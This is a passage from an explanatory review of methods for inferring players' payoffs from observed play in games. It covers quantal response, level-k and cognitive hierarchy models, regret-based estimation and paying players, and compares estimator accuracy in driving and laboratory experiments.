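*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* applies logit QRE to zero-sum games in which the payoff is a weighted sum of known features. Each player maximizes their average payoff plus 1/λ times the entropy of their own strategy, which gives the same exponential rule. If the players have m and n actions, comparing each player's actions with a baseline action gives m + n − 2 linear equations for the weights. The data determine the weights only if there are at least as many independent equations as weights. With ten actions each, there are 100 payoffs but only 18 equations, so the observer can recover at most 18 weights.

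We can try this on Game 1, where the two players' payoffs always add up to the same total. The unknown x therefore also determines what the column player gets at up-left, so each player's choices provide an equation for it. With λ = 1.05, the row players' equation gives x = 10.1, but the column players' equation gives 2.0. The method combines the two equations by least squares, which gives 10.0. The row players' equation dominates because x counts in 69% of a row player's rounds and in only 8% of a column player's.

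When the equations determine the weights, the squared error in the payoffs falls in inverse proportion to the number of observations and grows with m² + n². The observer still has to supply λ.

### Why noisy followers reveal more

Noise in people's choices can make it faster to infer their rewards. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) studies games where a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it. For instance, a park might announce how often rangers will patrol each area, and a poacher then picks an area. If the poacher always makes the best choice, that choice shows only which area is best for him under that schedule. To learn how much better it is than the others, the rangers would have to keep adjusting the schedule until he switched. Earlier work had shown that, in the worst case, the number of trials needed to learn how to lead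 against a perfect follower grows exponentially with the size of the game.

A follower who obeys the logit rule reveals the size of each difference through the frequency of mistakes. Wu, Fang and colleagues prove that if the leader has m actions and can see the follower's exact probabilities, then m well-chosen strategies are enough to recover all the follower's payoff differences, however many actions the follower has. If the leader sees only individual choices, the number needed is proportional to

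m · log(mn/δ) / (ρε²),

where n is the number of follower actions, δ is the permitted chance of failure, ε is the permitted error after multiplying payoffs by λ, and ρ is the probability of the follower's rarest response.

The benefit is greatest at moderate levels of noise. Suppose one action is better than another by 1 point, and the leader sees 1,000 choices. At λ = 2, the follower errs 12% of the time, and the leader can measure the difference to within about 0.05. At λ = 0.1, the choices are so nearly random that the leader's estimate is typically off by 0.6. At λ = 10, the leader will probably see no mistakes, and so will learn only which action is better. Wu, Fang and colleagues likewise found in simulations that very low and very high precision both slowed learning.

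They also give an example where a leader needs to know about an action that a perfect follower would never take.

| Leader's payoff, follower's payoff | Follower's action 1 | Follower's action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's action 1 | 100, 0.9 | 0.9, 1 |
| Leader's action 2 | −99, 0.9 | 1.1, 1 |

Against a perfect follower, who always chooses action 2, the leader should also choose action 2 and earn 1.1. But at λ = 8 the follower chooses action 1 in 31% of rounds. The leader would then lose an average of 30 by choosing action 2 and gain 32 by choosing action 1.

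Wu, Fang and colleagues tested their method only on simulated followers because they couldn't get suitable data on people. They also assume that the leader knows λ, but the experiments they cite give a wide range for it, from 4 to 16 when payoffs run from 0 to 1. If the true λ is 4 and the leader assumes 8, every inferred payoff difference will be half its true size, though the inferred ranking of the follower's actions will still be correct.

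### Mistakes from small samples

People may also err because they have seen too little of their opponents. In an action-sampling equilibrium, another of the models that Selten and Chmura compared, each player recalls a small random sample of opponents' past actions and chooses the best response to it. Noti uses samples of 12, the size that best fits the students' behaviour. With x = 10, a row player in Game 1 should go up only if the sample contains at least 11 lefts. When column players go left 69% of the time, this happens in 7.4% of samples, close to the 7.9% of the time that row players went up.

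The observer can't solve for x with a formula here, because a small change in x usually leaves the best response to every sample unchanged. Noti instead tries many values and keeps those whose predicted frequency is closest to the observed one. In Game 1, any x between 9.9 and 11 gives a predicted frequency of 7.4%, and Noti takes the middle of that range, about 10.5. The sample size plays the same role as λ, and fitting it also required knowing the payoffs.

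### Inference from low regret

All the models so far assume that behaviour has settled into a stable pattern. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos proposed a weaker assumption in 2015 for inferring how much advertisers value the places they bid for beside search results. As Noti recounts, they assumed only that advertisers keep their regret low over time. For a candidate payoff x, a player's average regret over T rounds is

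regret(x) = (1/T) · [max over a of Σ u(a, a₋ᵢᵗ; x) − Σ u(aᵢᵗ, a₋ᵢᵗ; x)], summed over rounds t,

where aᵢᵗ is the player's action in round t and a₋ᵢᵗ is what the others did.

The observer chooses how much regret to tolerate, and every x that keeps regret within this limit is consistent with the data. If the observer uses the average frequencies in Game 1 and treats the two players' choices as independent, tolerating an average regret of 0.2 points per round allows any x between 9.8 and 13.8. A limit of 0.1 narrows the range to between 11.7 and 13.7, which excludes the true value of 10. Real row players had a regret of about 0.19. Regret is smallest at x = 13.5, the same as the equilibrium estimate, so choosing the x with the least regret doesn't correct for mistakes.

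Assuming low regret is more useful when behaviour changes over time. Suppose the column player goes left for 100 rounds and then right for 100 rounds, and the row player follows by going up and then down. Each action occurs half the time, so the equilibrium formula gives x = 19. But if x is 10, the row player still did better than any fixed action would have, and the assumption of no positive regret requires only that x be at least 9. We can infer from the data that up is better than down against left, but not by how much.

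**Quantal regret.** Nisan and Noti turned the range into a single estimate in 2017. They assume that values of x that imply less regret are exponentially more likely, and take the weighted average

x̂ = Σ x · exp(−κ · regret(x)) / Σ exp(−κ · regret(x)),

summed over a grid of possible values. The constant κ measures how strongly players avoid regret. As κ grows, the estimate approaches the value with the least regret, and at zero it is the middle of the grid.

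Noti uses κ = 3 and a grid from 0 to 22, the range of payoffs in the experiments. For the average frequencies in Game 1, this gives an estimate of about 9.5 for x. The estimate is well below 13.5 because row players rarely went up. If x is lower than 13.5, going up was a mistake, but they did it so rarely that it caused little regret. If x is higher, going down was a mistake, and they did it in 92% of rounds. The weights therefore fall slowly below 13.5 and steeply above it.

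Part of this correction comes from the range of payoffs on the grid. If the observer also considered payoffs down to −20, the estimate would fall to about 8.0. The method therefore needs reasonable limits on the payoff as well as a value for κ, but it doesn't require players to have correct beliefs or a stable pattern of behaviour. Noti tested it and the other estimators by hiding each payoff in the experimental games in turn.

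### Paying people to reveal their payoffs

An observer who can change the game can prompt informative behaviour instead of waiting for it. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the observer can pay players for particular actions. Suppose going is worth 0.6 more to a ramp driver than waiting. The observer starts by paying 1 for either action. After each round, the observer slightly lowers the payment for the action the driver chose and raises the other by the same amount. If the driver keeps going, the payment for waiting rises until going is no longer the better choice. Over many rounds, the average payments approach 0.7 for going and 1.3 for waiting, so the observer can infer the 0.6 from their difference.

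This works because the observer and the driver are in effect playing a zero-sum game, in which the observer tries to minimize the driver's payoff, including payments. The observer's only equilibrium strategy is to make every action equally attractive to the driver. When both players in a zero-sum game keep their regret low, their average strategies approach an equilibrium, so the observer doesn't need to know how the driver learns. Halving the permitted error takes about four times as many rounds.

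It would be simpler to keep raising the payment for waiting until the driver switched, but the moment of switching might reveal little about current incentives because learners remember earlier rounds. A driver who has done much better than any fixed action would have done could ignore new payments for a long time and still have low regret.

With several players, the observer pays all but one of them enough to stick to chosen actions, measures the remaining player's payoffs, and repeats this for every combination. The observer also sends each player a private signal that distinguishes the rounds used to measure that player's payoffs from the rest. Players must have low regret for each signal separately. This procedure also covers outcomes that the players don't reach on their own, such as both hunters chasing hare when they have settled on hunting stag.

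Payments also have a known size, so they fix the scale of the payoffs without estimating λ. But they can't reveal any part of a player's payoff that doesn't depend on that player's own action, such as how much a driver dislikes heavy traffic that would be there whatever the driver did.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove that the number of rounds grows polynomially with the number of possible outcomes. They also prove that, ignoring logarithmic factors, every method needs at least as many rounds as the number of outcomes times the number of players. For seven drivers with four routes each, that is more than 100,000 rounds. The total payment grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so measuring everyone's payoffs in even a modest game could be very expensive.

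## Allowing for limited depth of reasoning

Quantal response equilibrium allows for mistakes but assumes that people have correct beliefs about what others will do. Wrong beliefs explain a guess of 33 in the guessing contest better than mistakes do. Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models drop the assumption of correct beliefs and describe how people work out what to expect from others.

### Reasoning in steps

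The observer first assumes how level-0 players, who don't reason about the others, would act. A level-1 player then chooses the best response to level-0 opponents, a level-2 player chooses the best response to level-1 opponents, and so on. If level-0 players pick at random, the common guesses of 33 and 22 in the guessing contest are the level-1 and level-2 choices. Calculating the level-k choice takes k steps and doesn't require solving for an equilibrium.

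Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012) survey these models in *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*. Players above level 0 are rational given their beliefs and depart from equilibrium only because those beliefs come from a simple model of other people. The experiments in the survey suggest that most people reason one to three steps.

The table shows the results of applying the procedure to the earlier merge payoffs under two assumptions about level-0 drivers. The first is that they act at random, and the second is that they always give way to the other driver.

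| Level | Merging driver (random level-0) | Through driver (random level-0) | Merging driver (level-0 gives way) | Through driver (level-0 gives way) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Waits | Yields | Goes | Holds speed |
| 2 | Goes | Holds speed | Waits | Yields |
| 3 | Waits | Yields | Goes | Holds speed |

If level-0 drivers choose at random, a level-1 merging driver expects the through driver to yield half the time. Going would then give an average payoff of −1.5 and waiting 0.5, so the merging driver waits. A level-1 through driver yields for a similar reason. When the two meet, the through driver slows down for a car that doesn't move, and an observer who assumes equilibrium would mistake this for a preference for yielding. Two level-2 drivers crash because each expects the other to be cautious. A level-1 driver and a level-2 driver end up in one of the two pure equilibria, although neither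 was trying to find one.

If half the drivers are level-1 and half are level-2, one driver goes and the other yields in 50% of merges, compared with 37.5% in the mixed equilibrium. Crawford and colleagues use a level-k model to explain a similar pattern in market-entry experiments, where people coordinated better than the mixed equilibrium predicts. Drivers in the merge would go and yield equally often, so an observer who assumed a mixed equilibrium would underestimate the cost of a crash, as they would if they pooled film from two towns.

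In a cognitive hierarchy model, a player responds to a mixture of all the lower levels. If L(j) is the share of people at level j, a level-k player believes that the share of opponents at level j is

L(j) / [L(0) + L(1) + … + L(k − 1)].

A level-2 merging driver therefore assumes that some through drivers are level-0 and act at random, while others are level-1 and always yield. With the merge payoffs, this driver goes only if level-1 drivers outnumber level-0 drivers. Otherwise, the risk of meeting a level-0 driver who holds speed is too great.

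### Where the reasoning starts and where it leads

Changing the assumption about how level-0 players behave reverses every row of the table. The same cautious driver is level-1 under one assumption and level-2 under the other, so an observer can interpret a level only after specifying what level-0 players do.

The assumed level-0 behaviour also affects the inferred payoffs. Let A again be the merging driver's gain from going when the other car yields, and C the loss from going when the other car holds speed. If a level-1 driver waits and expects level-0 drivers to choose at random, yielding half the time, the observer can conclude only that C is at least as large as A. If the driver expects them to yield nine times in ten, waiting implies that C is at least nine times A.

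Crawford and colleagues describe exceptions to the usual assumption that level-0 players choose at random. When an option has a label that stands out, level-0 players may favour it. When players can send messages before acting, modellers may assume that level-0 senders tell the truth and level-0 receivers believe them. These assumptions are plausible, but an observer has to make them before inferring payoffs from the data.

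More reasoning doesn't necessarily bring players closer to equilibrium. In the guessing contest, each level chooses two-thirds of the previous level's number, so the choices approach zero. In the merge, the choices alternate forever, and they can keep alternating even when players make mistakes. With precision λ = 1 and a random level-0, merging drivers go 12% of the time at level 1, 74% at level 2, 2% at level 3 and 86% at level 4. If λ is below 0.5, the choices settle as the level rises, but on the quantal response equilibrium rather than a Nash equilibrium. Crawford and colleagues note that in simple games, low-level players often make the same choices as equilibrium players, so we can't tell from their choices which model is right.

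### Inferring levels and rewards together

Tian and colleagues extend the noisy level-k model to Markov games and use it to infer rewards. They assume that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features and that each person keeps the same level throughout a recording. The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Start with a guess at everyone's reward weights.
2. Calculate how each person would act at each level under those weights.
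3. Use the recorded actions to estimate each person's level.
4. Adjust the weights to make the recorded actions more probable, then return to step 2.

In step 2, the others' level-(k − 1) policies are already known when the algorithm reaches level k. It therefore only has to solve a planning problem for one person at a time:

Qₖ(s, aᵢ) = E[rᵢ + γ · max Qₖ(s′, a′ᵢ)],

where Qₖ is the total reward that a level-k player expects from taking action aᵢ in state s and choosing well afterwards. The average E runs over what level-(k − 1) opponents would do, and the maximum over the player's next actions. The logit rule then turns these totals into probabilities of each action. Each player also assumes that opponents have the same precision as they do.

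Step 3 uses Bayes' rule. All levels start out equally likely, and after each action the algorithm updates

P(k | actions so far) ∝ πₖ(aₜ | sₜ) · P(k | earlier actions),

where πₖ(aₜ | sₜ) is how likely a level-k player was to take the action just observed. Suppose a merging driver may be level 1 or level 2, and speeds up. Using the percentages above, a level-2 driver does this 74% of the time and a level-1 driver 12%, so the probability of level 2 rises from 50% to 86%. If the driver then brakes, and the same percentages still apply, it falls to 65%.

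Changing the weights in step 4 changes both what a level-2 driver wants and how they expect a level-1 opponent to act. The algorithm therefore works out the effect on level 1 first, then on level 2, and so on. It also replaces the maximum in the formula with a smooth approximation, because the maximum can have a kink where the best action changes. Because the algorithm adjusts the weights in small steps, it may find weights that are only locally best.

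Tian and colleagues first tested the method on 30 simulated interactions in each of two games, a Pac-Man maze and a motorway merge. The players followed the level-k model, and the inferred weights correlated strongly with the true ones. The researchers treat the comparison with other methods on this data mainly as a sanity check, because the players behaved as their method assumes.

### The driving test

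They then used recorded traffic from the INTERACTION dataset. The algorithm learned from 30 forced merges, in which one car's lane was ending, and they tested the results on another 15. A driver's reward depended on progress, comfort and safety. Level-0 drivers pursued their immediate reward and treated other cars as stationary objects.

For comparison, Tian and colleagues used two methods that fix in advance how drivers reason. One assumes that everyone reasons a single step ahead. The other, a leader-follower method, assumes that each driver responds to the path the other car actually took. The team regenerated the test merges using each method's inferred rewards and player model.

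| | Inferred levels | One step of reasoning | Leader-follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the real paths | 10.86 | 17.38 | 24.02 |
| Correct predictions of who yields | 93% | 73% | 60% |

In one test merge, both drivers sped up at first. The merging driver then slowed slightly, saw the other car slow down, and went ahead. The method with inferred levels reproduced this sequence. The one-step method had both drivers yield at first, like the two level-1 drivers in the table, until the end of the lane forced the merging driver to move. The leader-follower method had the merging driver yield.

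The methods also inferred different rewards from the same film. With inferred levels, the merging driver's weights were balanced across all three features, while the through driver's were mainly on progress and comfort. With the one-step method, both drivers' weights were mostly on safety and comfort. With the leader-follower method, the through driver's weights emphasised either safety or progress, depending on the calculation's random starting values.

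Tian and colleagues find their result plausible because drivers with the right of way tend to leave safety to others. But a through driver who is confident that the merging car will give way could drive the same way while caring a lot about safety. Nobody knows these drivers' true rewards, so the test can't show which weights are right. The method did predict these merges better than the two alternatives, but with only 15 test merges, the gap between 93% and 73% is about three merges.

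The test also doesn't show that equilibrium methods do worse, because it didn't include one. The leader-follower method is the closest to one, since each driver responds to the other's actual path, but it doesn't require the regenerated paths to be best responses to each other.

The assumption of a fixed level may also be wrong. Tian and colleagues noticed in the traffic data that drivers sometimes seem to compete for a higher level at the start of a merge, each trying to dominate the other.

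### Distorted odds

A driver may also have a sensible forecast and still treat the odds in a way that a model of average rewards doesn't allow. In an earlier paper, *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games*, Tian, Sun and Tomizuka (2020) combine level-k reasoning with cumulative prospect theory, an account by Tversky and Kahneman of how people judge risks. In their version, a reward of x feels like x^α, with α below 1, so each additional unit of reward matters less. People also give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones, according to

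w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

Here γ measures how much people distort probabilities, not the discount factor. The simulations use α = 0.7 and γ = 0.5. With these values, a 90% chance of the better outcome gets a weight of only 59%, and a 10% chance gets a weight of 20%.

Suppose a merging driver believes that the through driver will yield nine times in ten. Under the earlier payoffs, going is better than waiting by 1.2 on average. The method requires positive rewards, so we add 6 to every payoff, which leaves the difference in averages unchanged. A driver who distorts the odds now values going at 2.9 and waiting at 3.6, and so waits. An observer who ignored the distortion would conclude that C is at least 18, when it is 6.

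Prospect theory also says that people feel losses more strongly than equal gains. The general formula includes this, but the part about losses drops out when all rewards are positive. The model that Tian and colleagues solve therefore covers attitudes to risk but not loss aversion.

In their simulations, two people had to leave a room through different doors without colliding. Level-0 people gave way, so level-1 people were aggressive and level-2 people were cautious, as in the right-hand half of the table. When people didn't distort the odds, pairs with one level-1 person and one level-2 person succeeded most often, and pairs of level-1 people succeeded least often. Distorting the odds made level-1 people less sure that the other person would give way, and pairs of them succeeded more often. It made level-2 people exaggerate the small chance that the other person would give way, and pairs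 that included a level-2 person succeeded less often.

The inference method then estimated the rewards, the distortion of probabilities and the levels from 100 simulated recordings. It identified the level correctly in 86% of cases for one player and 92% for the other. The inferred rewards had an average correlation of 0.88 with the true ones, compared with 0.54 for a leader-follower method that ignored both levels and risk. The simulated players followed the model exactly, so this tests the algorithm but not whether people behave as the model assumes.

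### Level-0 players who care about payoffs

If level-0 players choose at random, their actions contain no information about what they want. Assuming this may waste a lot of data if many people are at this level, as Wright and Leyton-Brown estimate. *Non-Strategic Econometrics (for Initial Play)* (Chui, Hartline and Wright, 2022) addresses this with the quantal-linear4 model, whose level-0 players look at the payoffs.

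The model mixes random choice with four simple rules. The table applies the rules to the merging driver.

| What the rule compares | Going | Waiting | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own best possible payoff | 2 | 1 | Going |
| Own worst possible payoff | −5 | 0 | Waiting |
| Largest possible total for both drivers | 3 | 3 | Neither |
| Smallest possible gap between the drivers' payoffs | 0 | 0 | Neither |

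(Going scores perfectly on the last rule because a crash hurts both drivers equally.)

Each rule applies the logit formula to these numbers with its own precision, λ₀. If λ₀ = 1, the probability of going is 73% under the best-payoff rule and less than 1% under the worst-payoff rule. The overall probability of an action is a weighted average of its probabilities under the four rules and random choice, and the observer estimates the weights from the data. If merging into a gap were worth 3 instead of 2, the probability of going would rise from 73% to 88% under the best-payoff rule and from 50% to 73% under the largest-total rule, but it wouldn't change for a level-0 player who chose at random.

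Wright and Leyton-Brown's original version, linear4, always picks the action that scores highest on a rule, so the predicted probabilities jump when a candidate payoff crosses a point where two actions tie and stay constant between those points. A search that improves its guess by small steps then has nothing to guide it. With the logit formula, the probabilities change smoothly. Chui found on simulated data that the search with linear4 often ended at an explanation that fitted worse than the true payoffs did.

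Chui and colleagues use quantal-linear4 as the level-0 model in a cognitive hierarchy, whose higher levels respond with the usual noise. They also add it to quantal response equilibrium, so that a fixed share of players follow the level-0 rules and the rest respond noisily to the actual behaviour of the whole population. These strategic players have correct beliefs, unlike the higher levels of a cognitive hierarchy. In experiments with known payoffs, the choice of level-0 model mattered more for inferring what people wanted than the choice between these two models of the strategic players.

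Chui presents the four rules as regularities that predict well. They are not a complete theory of unreflective behaviour, and he accepts that with so many adjustable parameters, different settings might explain the same data. In his simulations, the inferred value was still very close to the true one when the model was correct, though the estimated depth of reasoning was slightly too high.

### When a level and a reward explain the same choice

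Allowing for levels gives the observer another way to explain every action. Suppose that merging drivers go 12% of the time, and the observer knows that λ is 1, A is 2 and level-0 drivers act at random. If the merging drivers are level 1, they expect through drivers to yield half the time, and C must be 6. If they are level 2, they expect through drivers to be level 1 and yield 88% of the time, so they would hold back this often only if C were about 32. The observer can't tell which explanation is right from film of these merges, however much of it there is.

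The observer can separate them by changing something that matters only to the other driver. Suppose that through drivers now receive a bonus of 1 for yielding. Level-1 merging drivers ignore other people's payoffs, so they still go 12% of the time. Level-2 merging drivers now expect the other car to yield 95% of the time, so they go 60% of the time. This test relies on level-0 drivers choosing at random. If level-0 through drivers also responded to the bonus, level-1 merging drivers would take it into account.

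Economists call this kind of condition an exclusion restriction, because it excludes some variable from one player's payoff while allowing it to affect a rival's. In *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games*, Aguirregabiria and Magesan apply it to games over time and show that it lets an observer test whether players' beliefs are correct. To recover payoffs when beliefs are wrong, the observer also needs reliable estimates of those beliefs for some values of the variable.

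The underlying difficulty is that beliefs and payoffs enter a choice together. In *Identification of Firms' Beliefs in Structural Models of Market Competition* (Aguirregabiria, 2019), a firm that is deciding whether to enter a market compares its entry cost with an expected profit. With one rival, that expected profit is

B · (profit if the rival enters) + (1 − B) · (profit if it stays out),

where B is the firm's own estimate of the chance that the rival will enter. Equilibrium methods replace B with the frequency in the data. Without that assumption, an observer who sees only the firm's decisions can't tell a low estimate of B from a high tolerance for competition.

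Aguirregabiria gives an example from the early years of fast food in the UK. McDonald's considered how many restaurants Burger King had in an area when deciding whether to open another of its own, but Burger King hardly responded to the number of McDonald's restaurants. Standard equilibrium models of entry can't explain this if the two chains compete for customers. Burger King may have misjudged what McDonald's would do. Data on revenues or costs can help settle such questions, because they provide information about profits that doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs.

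Changes in behavior over time can also help distinguish beliefs from payoffs. After the UK deregulated part of its electricity market, firms' bids varied widely in the first year and changed often. The range narrowed sharply during the next year, and after three years the bids were very stable. Demand and costs hardly changed over this period, so changing beliefs are a more likely explanation than changing payoffs.

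### Separating beliefs from values in auctions

In a first-price auction, a bidder with wrong beliefs still chooses the best bid given those beliefs. The inversion formula from earlier then becomes

v = b + W(b) / W′(b),

where W(b) is the bidder's own estimate of the chance of winning with a bid of b, and W′(b) is how fast that estimate rises with the bid. The equilibrium formula takes W from the observed bids.

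Suppose that values lie between 0 and 1, and that level-1 bidders expect rivals to bid at random over the same range. With two bidders, W(b) = b, so a level-1 bidder bids half their value. If values are spread evenly, this is also the equilibrium bid. Level-1 reasoning of this kind therefore can't explain why people bid too much in experiments with evenly spread values, which most auction experiments use.

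The two models differ when low values are more common, for example when the chance that someone's value is below v is √v. In equilibrium, each of two bidders then bids a third of their value, but level-1 bidders still bid half. An observer who assumed equilibrium would multiply each bid by 3 instead of 2 and overestimate every value by 50%.

Comparing auctions with different numbers of bidders can reveal the error. If the same kind of level-1 bidders meet in groups of three, the equilibrium formula overestimates their values by 33%, and in groups of six by 17%. The inferred values fall as the groups get larger, although the bidders' true values haven't changed. Grundl and Zhu (2015) use such variation in *Identification of First-Price Auctions With Biased Beliefs* to estimate bidders' values separately from their beliefs about one another's values. Their method works only if the number of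 bidders isn't a sign of how valuable the object is. In their example application, they could not reject the hypothesis that bidders' beliefs were correct.

An (2017) reaches a different conclusion in *Identification of first-price auctions with non-equilibrium beliefs*. He treats each bidder's level of reasoning as a hidden variable, and recovers levels and values with methods economists developed for data with measurement errors. His results for US Forest Service timber auctions suggest that bidders' beliefs differ from one another and are not in equilibrium. The two results need not conflict, because An allows any bidder to be at one of several levels, while Grundl and Zhu allow wrong beliefs about values.

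### What known payments can fix

Even with the right levels, the observer needs something to fix the scale of the payoffs. Chui uses money for this, like the toll in the earlier example. Suppose each outcome gives a player x units of some good and a payment p, so the payoff is vx + p. The observer knows x and p and wants to infer v, the value of one unit. The known payments also let the observer estimate λ. When Chui removed the payments, the estimates of v were wrong by up to a factor of ten.

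The accuracy also depends on which actions are available. If two actions give xᵢ and xⱼ units, and the observed frequency of each action is within a small proportion ε of its true probability, Chui shows that the error in v is at most about

2ε / (λ · |xᵢ − xⱼ|).

Doubling either the difference in units or the players' precision halves this bound. The result assumes that the opponents' behaviour is known and that the player follows the logit rule, so it covers sampling error but not errors from a wrong model of how people reason.

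Payments don't reveal how deeply a particular person reasons. Chui generated some of the experimental games at random and kept only those in which adjacent levels would act differently, in order to estimate each participant's level. This proved infeasible because, at the low precision realistic for people, choices were too noisy. The cognitive hierarchy estimates therefore describe how levels are distributed across the population, and can't be used to tell whether a particular person who chose badly had the wrong beliefs or made a mistake.

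## Tests in which the true payoffs were known

An inferred payoff can be wrong even when the model behind it predicts behaviour well. For example, the rewards that Tian and colleagues inferred from recordings of drivers merging can't be checked, because nobody knows what those drivers wanted. Researchers know the true rewards in tests on simulated players, but those players usually follow the model that the method assumes. To judge an inferred payoff, researchers need data on how real people behaved and an independent record of what each outcome was worth to them.

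In a laboratory experiment, the experimenter attaches a sum of money to every outcome and records what people do. The experimenter then gives an estimator the record of play and only some of the payoffs, and compares its estimates of the rest with the true figures. Noti points out that real-world data don't allow this comparison, because nobody knows the players' true values. Electricity generation is a partial exception, since researchers can work out what a power station costs to run from its efficiency and the price of fuel.

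These laboratory tests treat the money participants can earn as their true payoffs. A student who enjoys winning auctions may want the object more than the experimenter's payment implies, but an estimate that reflected this would count as an error. So would an estimate that reflected someone's willingness to give up a few cents to cooperate.

### One hidden payoff in a repeated game

Noti used data from twelve of Selten and Chmura's two-by-two games, including Game 1. The data cover 108 sessions of eight players each. For each session, Noti hid each of the game's eight payoffs in turn and had six methods estimate it from the other seven payoffs and the session's average frequencies of play. Each method therefore produced 864 estimates. The payoffs ranged from 0 to 22, and Noti restricted every estimate to that range.

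Earlier sections described four of the methods: Nash equilibrium, QRE, quantal regret and action sampling, in which each player responds to a remembered sample of 12 of the opponents' past actions. The other two also come from Selten and Chmura's comparison. In payoff sampling, players recall six payoffs from each of their own actions and choose the action with the larger total, without considering the opponent. In impulse balance, players who see that their other action would have given a higher payoff feel an impulse to switch to it, with losses counting double, and their behaviour settles where the impulses in each direction are equal.

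| Method | Root mean squared error | Average error | Estimates within 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantal regret | 2.32 | 2.09 | 81% |
| Action sampling | 2.39 | 2.04 | 85% |
| Payoff sampling | 2.59 | 2.18 | 85% |
| Impulse balance | 2.81 | 2.44 | 82% |
| QRE | 2.82 | 2.25 | 83% |
| Nash equilibrium | 3.41 | 2.99 | 69% |

The root mean squared error squares each error before averaging, so it gives more weight to large errors. Each of the four behavioural equilibrium models did significantly better than Nash equilibrium by this measure. Quantal regret had the lowest error, but its lead was statistically significant only against impulse balance. The behavioural models often came very close to the true payoff but occasionally missed it by a lot. Quantal regret seldom hit the true payoff exactly but also seldom missed it by much, as one would expect of a method that averages over a range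 of possible payoffs.

Assuming Nash equilibrium gave especially poor estimates in Game 1. When applied to the average frequencies of play, it gave estimates of the row player's four payoffs with a root mean squared error of about 6.0. Ignoring the data and guessing 11, the middle of the permitted range, for every payoff would have given an error of 5.6. The error of the Nash estimates across all the games was only 3.41, so they must have been much more accurate in some of the others.

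The four behavioural models fit the students' choices about equally well, but the two sampling models recovered payoffs significantly better than impulse balance did. Noti suggests that inference may be more sensitive than prediction to differences between models. A small error in a predicted frequency can correspond to a large error in a payoff, as it did for the column player's up-left payoff in Game 1.

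The comparison favours QRE and the sampling models in one respect, because QRE's precision and the sampling models' sample sizes come from fitting these same games with all the payoffs known. For quantal regret, Noti instead set the constant by a rule of thumb. She then tried learning it for each game from the other eleven, and the ranking stayed the same.

The task was also much easier than most real ones. The observer knew seven of the eight payoffs, which fixed the scale, and every game had a single equilibrium. Limiting estimates to between 0 and 22 helped too. When Noti allowed estimates of up to 40, every method's errors grew, and impulse balance did worse than Nash equilibrium. Even with the 0 to 22 limits and the other advantages, the best methods were off by an average of about 2 points, or a tenth of the range.

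### Games that people see once

Chui, Hartline and Wright tested estimators on people who had no chance to practise. In the main test, 185 people recruited online played 24 games once each. Both players had three actions, the payoffs were random numbers between 0 and 100, and each participant played against the previous participant's choices. Participants earned an average of $4.08 for about ten minutes' work, of which $2.58 depended on how they played.

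The participants saw only the payoffs. Chui afterwards rewrote each payoff as some quantity of an imaginary good plus a payment. If one unit of the good is worth 20, for example, a payoff of 60 can become two units and a payment of 20. The estimator then estimated the value of a unit from the quantities, the payments and the participants' choices. Because the payoffs were split after the experiment, Chui could reuse the same choices with true values of 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80, and with 25 random splits for each value. With this design, nobody has to convince participants that an imaginary good is worth a particular amount to them. The design also leaves out any mistakes they would have made in adding up goods and payments.

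When the true value was 5, the Nash estimate had an average relative error of 10.41, so it was off by about 52 on average. A cognitive hierarchy model with quantal-linear4, the level-0 model whose players look at payoffs, had an average relative error of 0.06, or about 0.3. When the true value was 80, the relative errors were 0.20 for the Nash estimate and 0.05 for the cognitive hierarchy model.

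The first comparison probably exaggerates the harm from assuming equilibrium. Chui drew the quantities from a range that shrinks as the true value rises. The maximum is about 20 units when a unit is worth 5, and 1.25 units when it is worth 80. A guess of twice the true value therefore distorts the payoffs by the same amount in both cases, and a method that always found the best-fitting value should have roughly the same relative error whatever the true value is. QRE comes close, with errors between 0.10 and 0.14, and so does the cognitive hierarchy with quantal-linear4, but the Nash error falls from 10.41 to 0.20.

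Chui does not explain the effect of the true value. The most likely reason is that the computer's search often stopped before it reached the best-fitting value. Chui represented Nash equilibrium using the logit rule with a precision of 100, which makes the quality of the fit change abruptly as the guess changes. If the search did stop early, the 20% error is a better guide to how much error the equilibrium assumption itself causes, and it is still four times the error of the best model.

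Chui then combined each model of strategic players with each model of level-0 players. The table shows how often the estimate fell within 10% of the truth, across all five true values.

| Strategic players | No level-0 players | Level-0 players choose at random | Level-0 players follow quantal-linear4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 12% | 10% | 69% |
| QRE | 50% | 33% | 70% |
| Cognitive hierarchy | – | 52% | 84% |
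| None | – | – | 45% |

Most of the improvement came from the level-0 model. Adding quantal-linear4 players to Nash equilibrium raised its success rate from 12% to 69%, and then replacing Nash equilibrium with a cognitive hierarchy raised it only to 84%, a difference within the margin of error. Without level-0 players, the Nash estimator can account for a bad choice only by changing its estimate of the good's value, whereas adding them allows the choice to be attributed to someone who was, for example, trying to get the largest number in the table. Players who choose at random can also account for bad choices, but their choices contain no information about the value. Quantal-linear4 may also have helped by making the best-fitting value easier to find.

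The comparison is cleaner for QRE, since its search seems to have worked at every true value. Adding quantal-linear4 to QRE cut the average error from 10–14% to 6–8%. Strategic reasoning still matters, because a model in which everybody is level-0 had errors of 11–14%. In the combined model, the estimated share of level-0 players varied from 42% to 79% with the set of games and the true value. If these figures are even roughly right, a model that treats level-0 choices as noise discards about half of the data.

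Errors in the estimated value also led to errors in predicted earnings. Chui fitted each model to half of the games and used it to predict participants' average earnings in the other half. When the true value was 80, the best predictions were off by 7% and the Nash prediction by 30%.

Quantal-linear4's advantage did not appear in every dataset. Chui collected three more sets of data, varying the order of the games and how they were chosen. In one, with 181 participants, all the models had errors between 10% and 35%, and none was significantly better than the others. Chui suspects that these games had too little contrast between actions for a sample of that size. The results on 86 similar games from an earlier study by Fudenberg and Liang resembled those of the main test but were less precise.

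### Students bidding for objects of known value

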